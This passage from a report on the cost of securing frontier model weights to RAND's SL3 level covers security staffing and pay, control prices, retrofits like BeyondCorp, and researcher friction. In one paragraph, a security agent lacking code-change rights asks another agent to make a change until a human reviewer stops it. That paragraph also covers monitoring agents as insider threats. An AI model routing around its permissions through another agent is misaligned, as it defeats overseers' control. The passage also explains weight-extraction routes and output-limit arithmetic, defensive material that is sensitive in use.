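| 100 or more | 22% | 59% | 19% |

IANS and Artico Search explained that small teams have to cover every basic job without enough people to specialize. A lab that meets RAND's minimum of 24 security staff would be in the second group. Nearly half of the security chiefs in that group said they were understaffed, even though most of them probably had less demanding security goals than the lab would.

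A lab can have enough security staff and still fall short of RAND's SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic below that level. If Anthropic's security share of staff has grown since 2024, it is probably now above 5 percent, so its shortfall would have to come from something other than team size.

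### Hiring while the lab grows

A growing lab has to hire security staff for the company it is about to become. The number it needs to add is:

*net hires = target security share × final headcount − current security staff*

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 30 of them in security, and plans to double in size within a year. At 2,000 employees, it would need 60 security staff to keep their share at 3 percent, 100 to reach RAND's 5 percent, and 160 to match Anthropic's 8 percent.

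The lab also has to replace people who leave. The table assumes that 15 percent of the security team leaves during the year, taking the team's size as the average of its starting and final sizes.

| Target share | Final security team | Net hires | Replacements | Total hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 5% | 100 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| 8% | 160 | 130 | 14 | 144 |

To reach 5 percent, the lab would have to hire a security specialist about every three working days. Security would account for 7 percent of its net growth, because the new hires also have to make up for the existing shortage. At a target of 8 percent, that share would rise to 13 percent.

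Security teams at most companies grow far more slowly. According to IANS and Artico Search, they grew by an average of 7 percent in 2025, contractors included, down from 31 percent in 2022. At 7 percent a year, the lab's team would take almost 18 years to grow from 30 to 100. Even at the 2022 rate, it would take about four and a half years.

Many of those companies weren't trying to expand their teams, so their growth rates don't show how fast a determined lab could hire. In 2025, 47 percent of security chiefs kept their teams the same size and another 8 percent cut them. Steve Martano of Artico Search said that security chiefs often have money for tools but not for more staff. A well-funded lab may have money for both, but it still has to find people to hire.

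Hiring delays also matter more when a lab is growing quickly. Suppose a lab doubles every year, always opens enough posts to bring security to 5 percent of its current headcount, and takes six months to fill them. By the time the new staff arrive, the lab is 41 percent larger and its security share is only 3.5 percent. If new staff need three months to learn the systems, trained security staff make up about 3 percent of the lab.

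The lab could avoid this by hiring security staff for the headcount it expects in six months. Security staff and open posts would then have to equal 7.1 percent of its current workforce. Managers would have to approve jobs that look unnecessary at the time, and if growth slowed, the lab would have a larger team than it had planned.

Growing more slowly would also reduce the number of security hires. If the lab grew from 1,000 to 1,500 people instead of 2,000, it would need 45 net security hires instead of 70. Contrary Research reported that Anthropic slowed its hiring to maintain quality after growing rapidly in 2024, with Amodei saying that "talent density beats talent mass".

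### Who can do the work and what labs pay them

The United States has many security jobs and workers, but few people have the experience AI labs want most. ResumeGeni's *Security Engineer Hub*, a careers page, cites official projections of about 16,000 openings a year for information security analysts and 29 percent job growth between 2024 and 2034. The 80 hires in the example above equal half a percent of a year's openings. But most analysts have never investigated a foreign intelligence service or designed controls for a cluster of AI chips.

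RAND also wanted an SL3 team to have experience from several leading organizations. Experience with state-level hackers is useful even to a lab that mainly worries about criminals, because ten skilled professionals working for several months can use some of the same methods. If only one team member has this experience, the lab falls below RAND's standard as soon as that person resigns, so a careful lab would hire at least two people who have it.

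Many people with this background come from government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

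In job advertisements that Huxiu described, OpenAI wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance. The investigator would search security logs for signs of an insider threat and work with lawyers and personnel staff. Anthropic wanted an engineer to track hacking groups that target AI labs, and an insider-risk specialist who could conduct sensitive interviews. These specialized jobs call for quite different skills, so a lab can't easily move a good engineer into an investigator's post.

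OpenAI offered the senior investigator a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000, plus equity and bonuses. That is 1.8 to 4 times the median pay of US information security analysts, which was $124,910 in May 2024, according to ResumeGeni. In early 2024, OpenAI advertised a less senior insider-risk job, requiring three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. Huxiu put pay for most insider-risk jobs at $200,000 to $500,000, and for heads of security at top companies at $1 million to $4 million, including shares.

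High pay has not solved the problem. A former US Secret Service agent quoted by Huxiu said that OpenAI and Anthropic were still struggling to fill these jobs. This is one person's opinion, but it is plausible because both labs want people from the same small group. One lab can outbid another, but that doesn't make the group larger in the short term, because it takes years to gain experience defending against state-level hackers.

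Rushed hiring can also let an impostor onto the security team, because a lab that is short of staff will be tempted to skip background checks and interviews to save time. According to Constantin, Anthropic warned in its filing for a share sale that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and would continue to do so. An impostor could do particular damage on the security team, whose members know where the defences are weak and may control who has access.

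Labs can also borrow specialists temporarily. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) described OpenAI's plan to bring in researchers from the security company Cathedral Systems to work with its teams and models. Outsiders may find flaws the lab's own staff missed, but after they leave, the lab still needs people to fix those flaws and monitor its systems.

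### How much work AI agents can take over

AI agents already do a good deal of security work at Anthropic. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, described how the security team, where he is deputy chief, uses the company's Claude models:

- **Design reviews.** Claude reads the plans for a new project and looks for ways to attack it. Clinton wrote that this saved most of the application-security team's time. Project teams can approve their own launches if Claude rates the risk as low enough.
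- **Code reviews.** Several agents check each proposed change, each looking for a different kind of problem. The share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16 to 54 percent.
- **Alerts.** When an alert goes off, Claude reads the logs, looks for the cause and writes a report. It sometimes writes a fix as well, but it cannot install the fix itself.
- **Large repairs.** Claude can rewrite tens of thousands of lines of code in days to remove a widespread weakness. Security chiefs used to have to ask other departments for engineers' time over several quarters.

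Clinton estimated that the automated code checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's Claude website. Anthropic sells Claude for this kind of work, so it has a commercial reason to present the results favourably.

AI also adds to the security team's work. Clinton wrote that Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and that Claude writes about 80 percent of the code the company adopts. If security review grew in step with the code, automation would have to cut human review time per line by 87.5 percent to keep the review team the same size. If it cut that time by half, the team would have to be four times as large.

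Attackers' use of AI creates more work too. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (April 2026) predicted that within 24 months AI models would find vast numbers of unnoticed bugs and combine them into working attacks. Defenders can use the same models to find the bugs first, but then have to fix them without breaking the lab's systems.

The agents also need supervision. Clinton reported that after one model upgrade, an agent that could investigate incidents but not change code asked another Claude agent to make a code change for it. A human reviewer stopped it. Anthropic now treats its agents as a new type of insider threat. It logs their actions, has people check a sample of their approvals, and tests new AI reviewers by trying to get malicious code past them.

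Clinton argued that several narrow agents are safer than one general reviewer because they don't share blind spots. Separate instructions probably help, but agents that run on the same model may still make the same mistakes. A lab should therefore be wary of letting two agents replace the two people that multiparty authorization requires. Anthropic still requires human approval for its most critical code.

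In the illustrative team of 24, agents could help most with the work of the 15 people who handle alerts, access to the weights, and devices and networks. Halving that work would free the equivalent of seven or eight people. Agents would help less with interviewing a suspected insider, inspecting a building or deciding who may copy the weights.

For now, a lab should plan to keep its security team at RAND's recommended minimum of 5 percent and use agents to help the team keep up with its work. Agents can do more now than when RAND set that minimum in 2024, so a lab may need fewer people. But there is also more code to check, attacks are faster, and Anthropic's published results don't show that a smaller team could keep criminals out. The lab should cut the team only if an outside red team finds that the defences hold with fewer people.

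## What the controls cost and what they add up to

A lab with 2,000 employees, 100 of them in security, would spend about $79 million a year on the SL3 baseline. This estimate comes from pricing each control separately, and the true figure could be from about $50 million to $200 million. More than half of the money would pay the security team. Hardware keys, login software and other items with public prices cost comparatively little. The most uncertain item is the extra cost of computing once the lab keeps the weights on dedicated machines and networks.

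RAND listed the SL3 controls without pricing them. Some of the prices here come from official documents and price lists. The rest are assumptions and are labeled as such in the text and tables.

### The security team

The loaded cost of an employee is everything the employer pays for that person in a year, including salary, equity, benefits and overhead. The US Department of Defense published hourly rates that include overhead in *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that set up a scheme for checking how well defence suppliers protect sensitive information. To estimate the scheme's cost, it used $54 for an IT specialist, $97 for a more experienced one and $191 for a director. Over a year of 2,080 paid hours, these rates come to about $113,000, $203,000 and $396,000.

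AI labs pay more than that. The base salary ranges OpenAI has advertised for insider-risk jobs have midpoints of $207,500 for less senior staff and $365,200 for a senior investigator. Adding 51 percent for benefits and overhead, as the Department of Defense did for its own staff, brings those midpoints to $313,000 and $551,000. A team split evenly between the two levels would cost an average of $432,000 per person, or $43 million for 100 people.

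This leaves out equity, which could be a large part of pay at a lab whose shares are rising. Giving each person an extra $200,000 a year in shares would add $20 million a year. Insider-risk investigators are scarce, but some of the team would do more ordinary work for lower pay.

### Costs that grow with headcount

The lab needs software to manage laptops, control logins and detect malware. Microsoft (2026) lists its top business package, Microsoft 365 E5, at $60 per user per month from July 2026, or $720 a year. That includes email and office software, which the lab would need anyway. Upgrading to E5 from the $39-a-month E3 package adds $252 per user per year. A lab that uses another company's office software could buy Microsoft's device, login, malware and data-protection tools separately for $42 per user per month. The estimate uses the full $720, which is probably too high for the security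 tools alone.

Microsoft's package doesn't cover all the security software a lab needs. In the 2025 survey by IANS and Artico Search, login tools and endpoint tools (which protect laptops and other devices) took 19 to 24 percent of security software budgets, depending on the company's revenue. The rest went on software for monitoring, networks, cloud systems, code and other areas. If the $1.4 million for Microsoft's package were 24 percent of the total, the lab would spend about $6 million on security software. The allowance for defence standards, described below, is large enough to cover the other $4.6 million.

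Hardware keys are cheap. Yubico's shop page lists the *YubiKey 5 NFC*, a common model, at $58, with 6 percent off orders of 200 or more. At the discounted price, giving each employee two keys, so that losing one doesn't lock anyone out, would cost about $109 per person, or $218,000 for all 2,000 people at the lab.

Background checks cost more because staff with sensitive access need extensive screening every six months. RAND suggested limiting the riskiest kinds of access to 100 people for running any code they like under an output limit, 50 for working directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 for copying the weights. Staff on other sensitive systems also need this screening, so the estimate assumes that it covers 15 percent of employees.

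| Item | Price per person | Basis | Cost for 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, login and malware software | $720 a year | Microsoft's list price | $1.4 million |
| Two hardware keys | $109, once | Yubico's list price | $0.2 million |
| Yearly background check | $200 | Assumption | $0.4 million |
| Extensive screening, twice a year for 300 people | $1,000 each time | Assumption | $0.6 million |

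These items total $2.7 million, or about $1,300 per employee. The table excludes laptops because researchers need them regardless of security. At an assumed $2,500 each, replaced every four years, laptops would cost $1.25 million a year.

### Costs that change little with size

Some services, such as outside monitoring of laptops and office accounts at night and on weekends, cost a small lab almost as much as a large one. The Department of Defense priced outside IT and security providers at $260 an hour. At that rate, keeping one analyst on duty for the 6,680 hours a year outside a 40-hour week would cost about $1.7 million. The real price may be well below that, because monitoring firms usually spread their analysts across several customers.

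A realistic red team is also expensive. Ten testers, to match the syndicates that SL3 is meant to stop, would cost $1.35 million for three months at $260 an hour. Testing the two layers of defence separately would double that to $2.7 million. Elite testers can probably charge more than an ordinary IT contractor, and at twice the rate the bill would be $5.4 million.

Formal audits cost far less. The Department estimated that an outside assessment against its main supplier standard would cost a larger company $112,345. Of that, $52,056 goes to the assessors, and most of the rest is the company's own staff time. An assessment against the tougher standard adds $39,021, all of it staff time because the government assessors don't charge. Including yearly paperwork, the two assessments cost about $54,000 a year over the three years they remain valid. A lab without defence contracts would probably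 have to pay private assessors for the second one as well.

Most of the cost of an insider-threat programme is pay for investigators, who are already in the security team. The estimate assumes another $1 million a year for outside lawyers, specialist tools and help with difficult investigations. Together, these four services cost $5.5 million.

### Guards and dedicated machines

At SL3, every route from a public space to the machines must pass through at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints. RAND also wanted the lab or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, to handle physical security. At an assumed $40 an hour, one guard post staffed around the clock costs $350,000 a year. If the 2,000-person lab has three data centres with two posts each and two offices with one patrol each, the eight posts and patrols would cost $2.8 million a year. Sweeping each of the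 five sites for hidden devices every month, at an assumed $10,000 a sweep, would add $600,000.

Dedicated computing is harder to price. A lab that uses a cloud provider needs dedicated machines for the weights and a network reserved for sensitive data. RAND's example was AWS GovCloud, which Amazon runs separately from its standard cloud. Frontier labs often rent whole clusters of chips for their exclusive use, so they may already have the dedicated machines. The extra cost would come from separate networks, gateways that enforce output limits, secure storage for encryption keys, and machines that stand idle because the lab can't lend them to less sensitive projects.

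The estimate assumes that the lab spends $3 million per employee on compute, or $6 billion a year, and that these measures add 0.25 percent, or $15 million. The $3 million is slightly below what Anthropic spent per employee in the first half of 2026, if Anthropic had 5,000 employees. The 0.25 percent is a guess. The extra cost could be close to zero if the lab's existing contracts already included everything. At 1 percent of compute, it would be $60 million, more than the pay of the whole security team.

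### What the Defense Department expects its suppliers to pay

RAND's SL3 list includes two American standards. NIST SP 800-171, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, contains 110 requirements for companies that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. CMMC Level 3 adds 24 tougher ones, meant to stop skilled, persistent attackers.

The Department was still drafting Level 3 when RAND wrote its report. The programme took effect in December 2024, and a second rule from the Department of Defense (2025) applied it to contracts from November 10, 2025. Under the programme's timetable, the Department could start requiring Level 3 in some contracts a year later, so the standard is now in use.

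The government has published cost estimates for both standards. Its estimates for NIST SP 800-171 come from DoD, GSA and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a proposed rule that would extend the standard to other government contractors. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Controlled Unclassified Information Rule Standardizes and Extends Cybersecurity Requirements* gives the figures.

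| Cost per company | Small | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-171, first year | $175,700 | $683,400 |
| NIST SP 800-171, each later year | $103,800 | $574,000 |
| CMMC Level 3, one-off | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| CMMC Level 3, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |

Meeting the two standards would cost a larger company an average of $8.9 million a year over five years, and a small one $1.1 million a year. The 24 extra requirements account for more than 90% of the larger company's total.

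These figures are only a rough guide for an AI lab. A defence supplier can often keep its sensitive files on a few isolated systems that a small group of employees use, but a lab's researchers work with the weights every day, and the lab also has to run the model for customers. The standards don't include a restricted interface for the weights or a cap on how much data can leave, so the lab would have to design both itself.

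The estimates are also coarse. The Department used one figure for every company that wasn't small, from a mid-sized engineering firm to an aircraft manufacturer. It expected only five larger companies and 45 small ones to be certified at Level 3 in the programme's second year, so it had little experience to draw on. After companies complained that its estimates for an earlier version of the programme were too low, it revised its method, but some commenters still thought the new figures left out costs.

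The estimates include labour, some of which a lab's own security team would do. Adding the full $8.9 million to the team's pay therefore counts some work twice. The full figure is still a useful allowance for the network equipment, monitoring software and engineering that the estimates don't price separately.

### The total for three sizes of lab

The table gives average yearly costs, with the one-off costs of the defence standards spread over five years. The team sizes are RAND's minimums. The smallest lab has one office and one data centre, and the largest has five offices and six data centres.

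| Cost per year | 200 employees | 2,000 employees | 5,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff (24, 100 and 250 people) | $10.4 million | $43.2 million | $108.1 million |
| Software, keys and background checks | $0.3 million | $2.7 million | $6.6 million |
| Monitoring, red team, audits and insider programme | $5.5 million | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Guards and sweeps | $1.3 million | $3.4 million | $7.3 million |
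| Defence standards | $5.0 million | $8.9 million | $8.9 million |
| Extra cost of compute | $1.5 million | $15.0 million | $37.5 million |
| **Total** | **$24 million** | **$79 million** | **$174 million** |
| Total per employee | $120,000 | $39,000 | $35,000 |
| Total as a share of compute spending | 4.0% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The 200-person lab pays about three times as much per employee as the others, mainly because it needs 24 security staff and a full red team regardless of its size. Its $5 million for defence standards is halfway between the official figures for small and larger companies. The small-company figure doesn't fit this lab because the Department of Defense assumed that small suppliers had simple systems and outsourced their IT, while a lab that spends $600 million a year on compute has complex systems despite having few employees.

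The total for the largest lab is probably too low, because it uses the smallest lab's costs for testing and monitoring. Even if testing and monitoring cost the largest lab three times as much, the total would rise by only $11 million.

Four assumptions matter most: the extra cost of compute and the security team's size, pay and equity. The next table starts from $79 million for the 2,000-person lab and changes one assumption at a time.

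| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Dedicated computing adds 1% to compute costs | $124 million |
| Dedicated computing adds nothing | $64 million |
| Security staff are 8% of employees instead of 5% | $105 million |
| Each security employee also gets $200,000 a year in equity | $99 million |
| The whole team earns the senior rate | $91 million |
| The whole team earns the less senior rate | $67 million |
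| The defence standards cost twice as much | $88 million |
| The red team charges twice as much | $81 million |
| Microsoft's package costs half as much | $78 million |

A lab with the less senior pay and no extra compute cost would spend $52 million. A lab with the larger team, senior pay, equity and a 1 percent compute surcharge would spend about $201 million. Negotiating hard over software licences makes almost no difference to the total, so the lab would do better to find out early what its cloud providers would charge for a separate network.

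### A check against ordinary security budgets

IANS and Artico Search found that companies spend an average of 39 percent of their security budgets on staff, 29 percent on software and 12 percent on outsourcing. The rest goes to projects, hardware, training and discretionary spending. The staff share has stayed between 37 and 39 percent since 2021. If the 2,000-person lab followed this pattern, its total security budget would be $111 million, given its $43 million security payroll. That is about 40 percent more than the itemized estimate.

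But this method assumes that a lab that pays its staff more also pays more for everything else. Microsoft charges the same for a licence whether the engineer who manages it earns $150,000 or $400,000. An ordinary company with 100 security staff at the Defense Department's rate of $203,000 each would spend $20.3 million on pay and, if its budget followed the survey's split, $31.7 million on everything else. Adding that $31.7 million to the lab's larger payroll gives $75 million, close to the itemized $79 million.

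The match is partly luck, because the $15 million for compute is a guess and ordinary companies have few costs like it. But the survey suggests that the estimate doesn't leave out a whole category of normal security spending. A lab should also expect to spend more than 39 percent of its security budget on staff, since the team's pay is 55 percent of the itemized estimate.

### What growth adds

A growing lab has to pay to install the controls before its yearly cost levels off. If the 2,000-person lab introduced the defence standards in a single year, the $21.1 million one-off cost would bring its total for that year to about $96 million.

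The lab would also have to find and remove stray copies of the weights, which are allowed under SL2 but not SL3. Full copies of a frontier model are large enough to find fairly easily, but compressed copies are harder to spot. RAND noted that a model can still work well with four-bit weights, which would make a copy a quarter of the size of one with 16-bit weights. Backups and old experiments may also contain copies that nobody remembers making.

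Permissions build up in a similar way. An engineer who moves to another team may keep access to the old team's systems, and a tool built for one experiment may keep its password for years. At SL3, nobody has permanent access to sensitive systems, so staff must renew their permissions regularly. Someone first has to work out who still needs what. This is manageable with 200 people but much harder after several years of rapid hiring and reorganization.

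Many research tools will need changes too. RAND warned that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work often needs full access to the weights, which none of the interfaces RAND approves allows. Suppose a lab has 50 such tools when it has 200 employees and 500 when it has 2,000, and each takes an engineer two weeks to convert. At $432,000 per engineer and 46 working weeks a year, converting them all would cost about $940,000 at 200 employees and $9.4 million at 2,000.

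Every new site adds fixed costs. Two guard posts and monthly sweeps at a new data centre would cost about $820,000 a year, before any security equipment. A new cloud provider may cost more to add, because the lab has to connect the provider's login system, logs, network rules and encryption key storage to its existing controls and test the result. If that took five security engineers a year, it would cost $2.2 million. A lab that signs up with a new provider to get scarce chips should count this work as part of the cost of the deal.

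### Installing controls early or adding them later

Google's move to its BeyondCorp security system is one of the best-documented examples of adding controls to a company that is already large. Before the move, a laptop on Google's internal network could connect directly to many company servers, and so could an attacker who got onto the network. BeyondCorp sends connections through gateways that check both the user and the device each time. This approach is called zero trust, and RAND wants SL3 labs to reach an advanced level of it.

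*How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017) dates the start of the project to 2010. Google later said the move had taken nearly a decade and was still evolving.

*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) explains why the migration took so long. Google first had to put a digital certificate on every device and upgrade its network equipment to check them. That took years, and Google needed several more before it could use its device inventory to decide how much access each device should have.

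The project team built a second network with the new rules and moved devices across gradually, rather than cutting off old connections to see what broke. It installed software on people's computers that recorded any traffic the new network would block. An automatic process moved the computers that had no such traffic, and engineers used the records from the others to identify which applications they had to fix. Once most web applications were ready, this process moved more than half of Google's devices within a year.

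The remaining applications were harder. Some design programs relied on shared network drives that didn't meet the new standards, and other software needed direct connections to servers that checked its licences. Google built encrypted tunnels for some of these and allowed temporary exceptions for essential services, but only if their owners had a definite plan to replace them. Later, the team moved whole sites to the new network by default, exempting only people whose jobs still depended on old applications.

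The slow approach limited disruption. At first, BeyondCorp caused 0.8 percent of the problems that Google's technical support staff handled, and by 2017 it caused 0.3 percent. Peck and colleagues roughly estimated that the time saved on remote access was worth more than the project cost. They all worked at Google, which was selling a related product, and they published no cost figures, so this isn't strong evidence that such projects pay for themselves. It does show that a retrofit can make some work easier.

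Planning alone can take a lot of expert time. When Google moved one of its main internal computing services to its own cloud in 2016, the planning took three to four months and involved about 15 specialists. If they had all worked on it full-time at the lab's average of $432,000 a year, the planning would have cost about $1.9 million. That is an upper limit for one service of this kind, because they probably didn't all work on it full-time and the project was a cloud migration rather than a security project.

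Defence suppliers were less successful. They had until the end of 2017 to meet NIST SP 800-171, but the Department of Defense let them list unfinished work in plans with no fixed end date. Some suppliers left those plans open for years, and a 2019 audit found that suppliers had not applied the rules consistently. The department's new scheme gives companies 180 days to close any gaps the assessors allow. A lab that permits exceptions during a retrofit should likewise give each one an owner and an expiry date.

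The Department estimates that Level 3 costs a small company $2.7 million to install and a larger one $21.1 million. Starting early may save a lab some money, but not the full difference, because it will still have to extend the controls to new people, sites and systems as it grows. The Department compared companies of different sizes and didn't follow any of them as they grew, so its estimates don't show how much a lab would save by starting early.

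There are good reasons to delay some controls. A young lab may have no model worth stealing, and it may soon abandon the systems it secures. RAND thought small and mid-sized organizations were usually better off with standard security products than with their own designs, which can introduce new weaknesses. AI agents have also made retrofitting cheaper since Google's project, because they can rewrite large amounts of code in days. They are less useful for deciding which researchers should lose access or persuading a team to give up a tool it likes.

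The best controls to install early are those that take little money or time now and would be hard to add later, such as hardware keys, central storage for the weights, permissions that expire and a standard interface for new research tools. A lab can wait to hire an elite red team until it has a valuable model to protect, because doing so won't require rebuilding its systems.

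## What the baseline costs researchers in time and freedom

If security controls take 15 minutes out of an eight-hour day, a researcher loses about 3 percent of their working time, and a group of 500 loses the equivalent of 16 people. The 15 minutes is an assumption, because Anthropic and OpenAI have described how their controls affect staff, but those accounts don't include the hours researchers lose. The actual loss depends mostly on how long people wait for approvals and how many of them need to look inside the model.

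### What changes in a working day

Most of a lab's staff would notice little difference between SL2 and SL3, but the difference would be large for the researchers and engineers who train models, study how they work or maintain the software around the weights.

| SL3 control | What a researcher has to do |
|---|---|
| No direct read access to the weights | Send work through an approved interface instead of opening the file |
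| Limits on how many people have access | Get one of a fixed number of places, or ask someone who has one to run the experiment |
| Expiring permissions | Renew access periodically, even in the middle of a project |
| Multiparty authorization | Get approval from at least two people for changes to sensitive code |
| Security review | Wait for security staff before taking a sensitive action |
| Fast updates | Install critical updates within two days or lose access |

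RAND reserved the reviews for sensitive actions, such as accessing the weights directly or editing the code of the interface that protects them. Running the model doesn't count as one, so a researcher who spends the day sending prompts and reading the answers may never need a review.

The limits on access are stricter. RAND caps output-limited access at 100 people, access to the isolated network at 50 and permission to make copies at 20. In a lab with 500 researchers, 100 places would cover one researcher in five. The caps don't rise with headcount, so in a lab with 1,250 researchers the same 100 places would cover about one in twelve. A researcher who wants to try an idea that needs this access may have to wait for a colleague to give up a place.

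Some of RAND's experts insisted that a lab can't secure its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND thought better interfaces could ease the conflict, because fewer people would then need the riskier kinds of access.

Renewing permissions takes little time. If 100 people renewed theirs every month and each renewal took ten minutes of staff time, the lab would spend 200 hours a year on it, about a tenth of one person's working year. The bigger problem is that a permission could expire overnight and stop an experiment, so the system should warn people before their permissions expire.

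Updates can disrupt a training cluster much more than a laptop. If a lab applied RAND's seven-day limit for updating production systems to its training machines and stopped them all for an hour every week, it would lose 0.6 percent of their time. It can avoid most of this loss by updating a few machines at a time while the others keep running, provided its training software can handle machines dropping out.

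### Three ways to work with hidden weights

Of the three interfaces RAND described, certified functions restrict researchers the most, because the security team has to approve each function before anyone uses it. For ordinary use, a function could accept text and return only the model's next word or the probabilities of possible next words.

RAND suggested two functions that would let trusted researchers design training to adjust a model without seeing its weights. The first takes an input, already converted into numbers, and returns the results from the model's last layer. The second takes gradients, which show how a change in the output would affect the error, and passes them back through the model.

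Small additions can make these functions unsafe. Researchers often want to write their own loss function, the formula that scores how wrong a model's answer is. RAND warned that an engineer who could run the model with any loss function and see the score could easily extract the weights. The formula could, for example, return a weight instead of a score. The security team therefore has to examine what each function could be made to reveal, which takes longer than checking that it works.

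In the output-limited environment, researchers can write any loss function they like without asking for each new one, because the system caps the total amount of data that leaves. But they have to decide which results are worth taking out.

An isolated network doesn't cap output within the room, so researchers can open the weights and print whatever they want. But they have to leave their phones outside and work without the internet, and they can use an AI assistant only if the lab installs one on that network. RAND considered isolated networks promising for work that needs the most flexibility, though more expensive and harder to expand.

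### Why common research tools don't fit

Many of the tools researchers use to fix or study models are designed for users who can read everything. An engineer using a debugger can pause a program and look at any value in its memory, including the weights if the program has loaded them. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model reaches its answers, often load the whole model into a notebook (a document that mixes code and results) to examine or change its internal values.

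Such tools fit none of RAND's three interfaces because this full access goes far beyond a fixed set of certified functions. They also usually run on machines connected to the rest of the lab's network, with no limit on how much data can leave.

The lab can still use the software. The same debugger could run inside the output-limited environment or on the isolated network, where researchers may run any code. But someone has to install it there, check the outside code it depends on, and change any feature that sends data elsewhere. A researcher who used to install a new tool in five minutes may have to wait days for the first approved version.

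This burden falls heavily on safety research because much of it involves looking inside models. A lab that converts its most profitable training tools first could leave interpretability researchers waiting. When OpenAI tightened security on its research systems in August 2026, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would move safety and alignment work (research on making models behave as intended) to the new systems first.

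### How tight an output limit has to be

RAND's example of an output limit is 400 kilobytes an hour from a server that holds the weights. That adds up to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 percent of a one-terabyte model, which is below the ceiling of 1 percent a year that RAND suggested for all outputs together.

RAND also suggested giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month and capping the number of accounts at, for example, 50. Together, those 50 researchers could remove 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 percent of the same model and 60 times the suggested ceiling.

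The monthly quota would still hinder a lone thief. If the model uses 16-bit weights, a compressed four-bit version would be 250 gigabytes, and one researcher would need almost 21 years to copy it out. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only five months, so a lab that adopts personal quotas also needs a cap on their combined total.

For a one-terabyte model, the 1 percent ceiling allows ten gigabytes a year, or about 17 megabytes a month for each of 50 researchers. As a safety margin, RAND advised labs to assume that the valuable part is at least ten times smaller than the file, because thieves can compress weights and part of a model may be useful. Each researcher would then get 1.7 megabytes a month, and even a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for the whole server would be 3.5 times too high.

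Whether researchers can work within these limits depends on what they need to take out:

| Monthly limit per researcher | Plain text, at 6 bytes a word | Charts, at 100 kilobytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 167 million words | 10,000 |
| 17 megabytes | 2.8 million words | 170 |
| 1.7 megabytes | 280,000 words | 17 |

Text is rarely a problem, because a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second, or 45 kilobytes an hour, according to a RAND estimate. But 17 charts a month is less than one per working day, which many researchers would find very restrictive.

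Raw data from inside a model is much larger. Suppose each layer of a model produces 10,000 numbers for every token, and each number takes two bytes. Recording one layer's response to a 1,000-token document would produce 20 megabytes, which would take 50 hours to export at 400 kilobytes an hour. The researcher has to analyze the data inside the environment and export only the conclusions, so the lab needs good charting and search tools there.

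RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would do little to stop theft and severely harm research. The size of the limit may explain part of the disagreement. Seventeen megabytes a month is probably enough for someone who analyses data inside the environment, while 1.7 megabytes would hinder their work. A limit set as a percentage of model size is less restrictive for larger models because it allows more data to leave.

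### What the lost minutes add up to

The simplest way to estimate friction is to divide the time that controls take by the length of the working day. Fifteen minutes could consist of the following tasks, all of them assumptions:

| Task | Frequency and length | Minutes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in with a hardware key | 20 times, 10 seconds each | 3 |
| Requesting access or approval | Once, 3 minutes | 3 |
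| Reviewing a colleague's request | Once, 4 minutes | 4 |
| Installing updates and restarting | 10 minutes a week | 2 |
| Moving results out of a restricted environment | Once, 3 minutes | 3 |

If the pace of research is proportional to the time researchers have, a group whose researchers each lose 15 minutes a day will be about 11 days behind after a year. The next table shows the cost for 500 researchers, assuming a loaded cost of $1 million each.

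| Minutes lost per day | Share of the day | Equivalent researchers | Delay after a year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 5 | 4 days | $5 million |
| 15 | 3% | 16 | 11 days | $16 million |
| 30 | 6% | 31 | 23 days | $31 million |
| 60 | 13% | 63 | 46 days | $63 million |

The baseline directly cost a lab with 2,000 employees about $79 million a year. Friction would cost as much if 500 researchers each lost 76 minutes a day to it.

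The model could overestimate or underestimate the lost time. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for scarce chips, a few lost minutes may not delay anything. But an interruption that breaks someone's concentration can lose them more time than the interruption itself takes. Friction may also put people off trying small, speculative experiments, and the lab's records would not show the experiments they never ran.

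### Waiting and idle computers

Waiting for an approval can cost more than asking for it. A researcher can usually do something else in the meantime, so only part of the wait is lost:

*minutes lost per day = active minutes + requests × minutes waited × share of the wait lost*

Suppose a researcher spends 15 minutes a day actively dealing with security controls and makes two requests, waiting 30 minutes for each and losing half of the waiting time. The researcher loses 45 minutes a day. Across 500 researchers, that equals the working time of 47 people, or a delay of 34 days a year. Cutting each wait to five minutes would reduce the daily loss to 20 minutes, while halving only the active work would reduce it to 37.5.

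Delays also add up when one step depends on another. A three-week experiment that needs five approvals, each taking half a working day, finishes two and a half days late even if the researcher does other work while waiting. If security reviewers work only office hours, a request made at seven in the evening could wait 14 hours.

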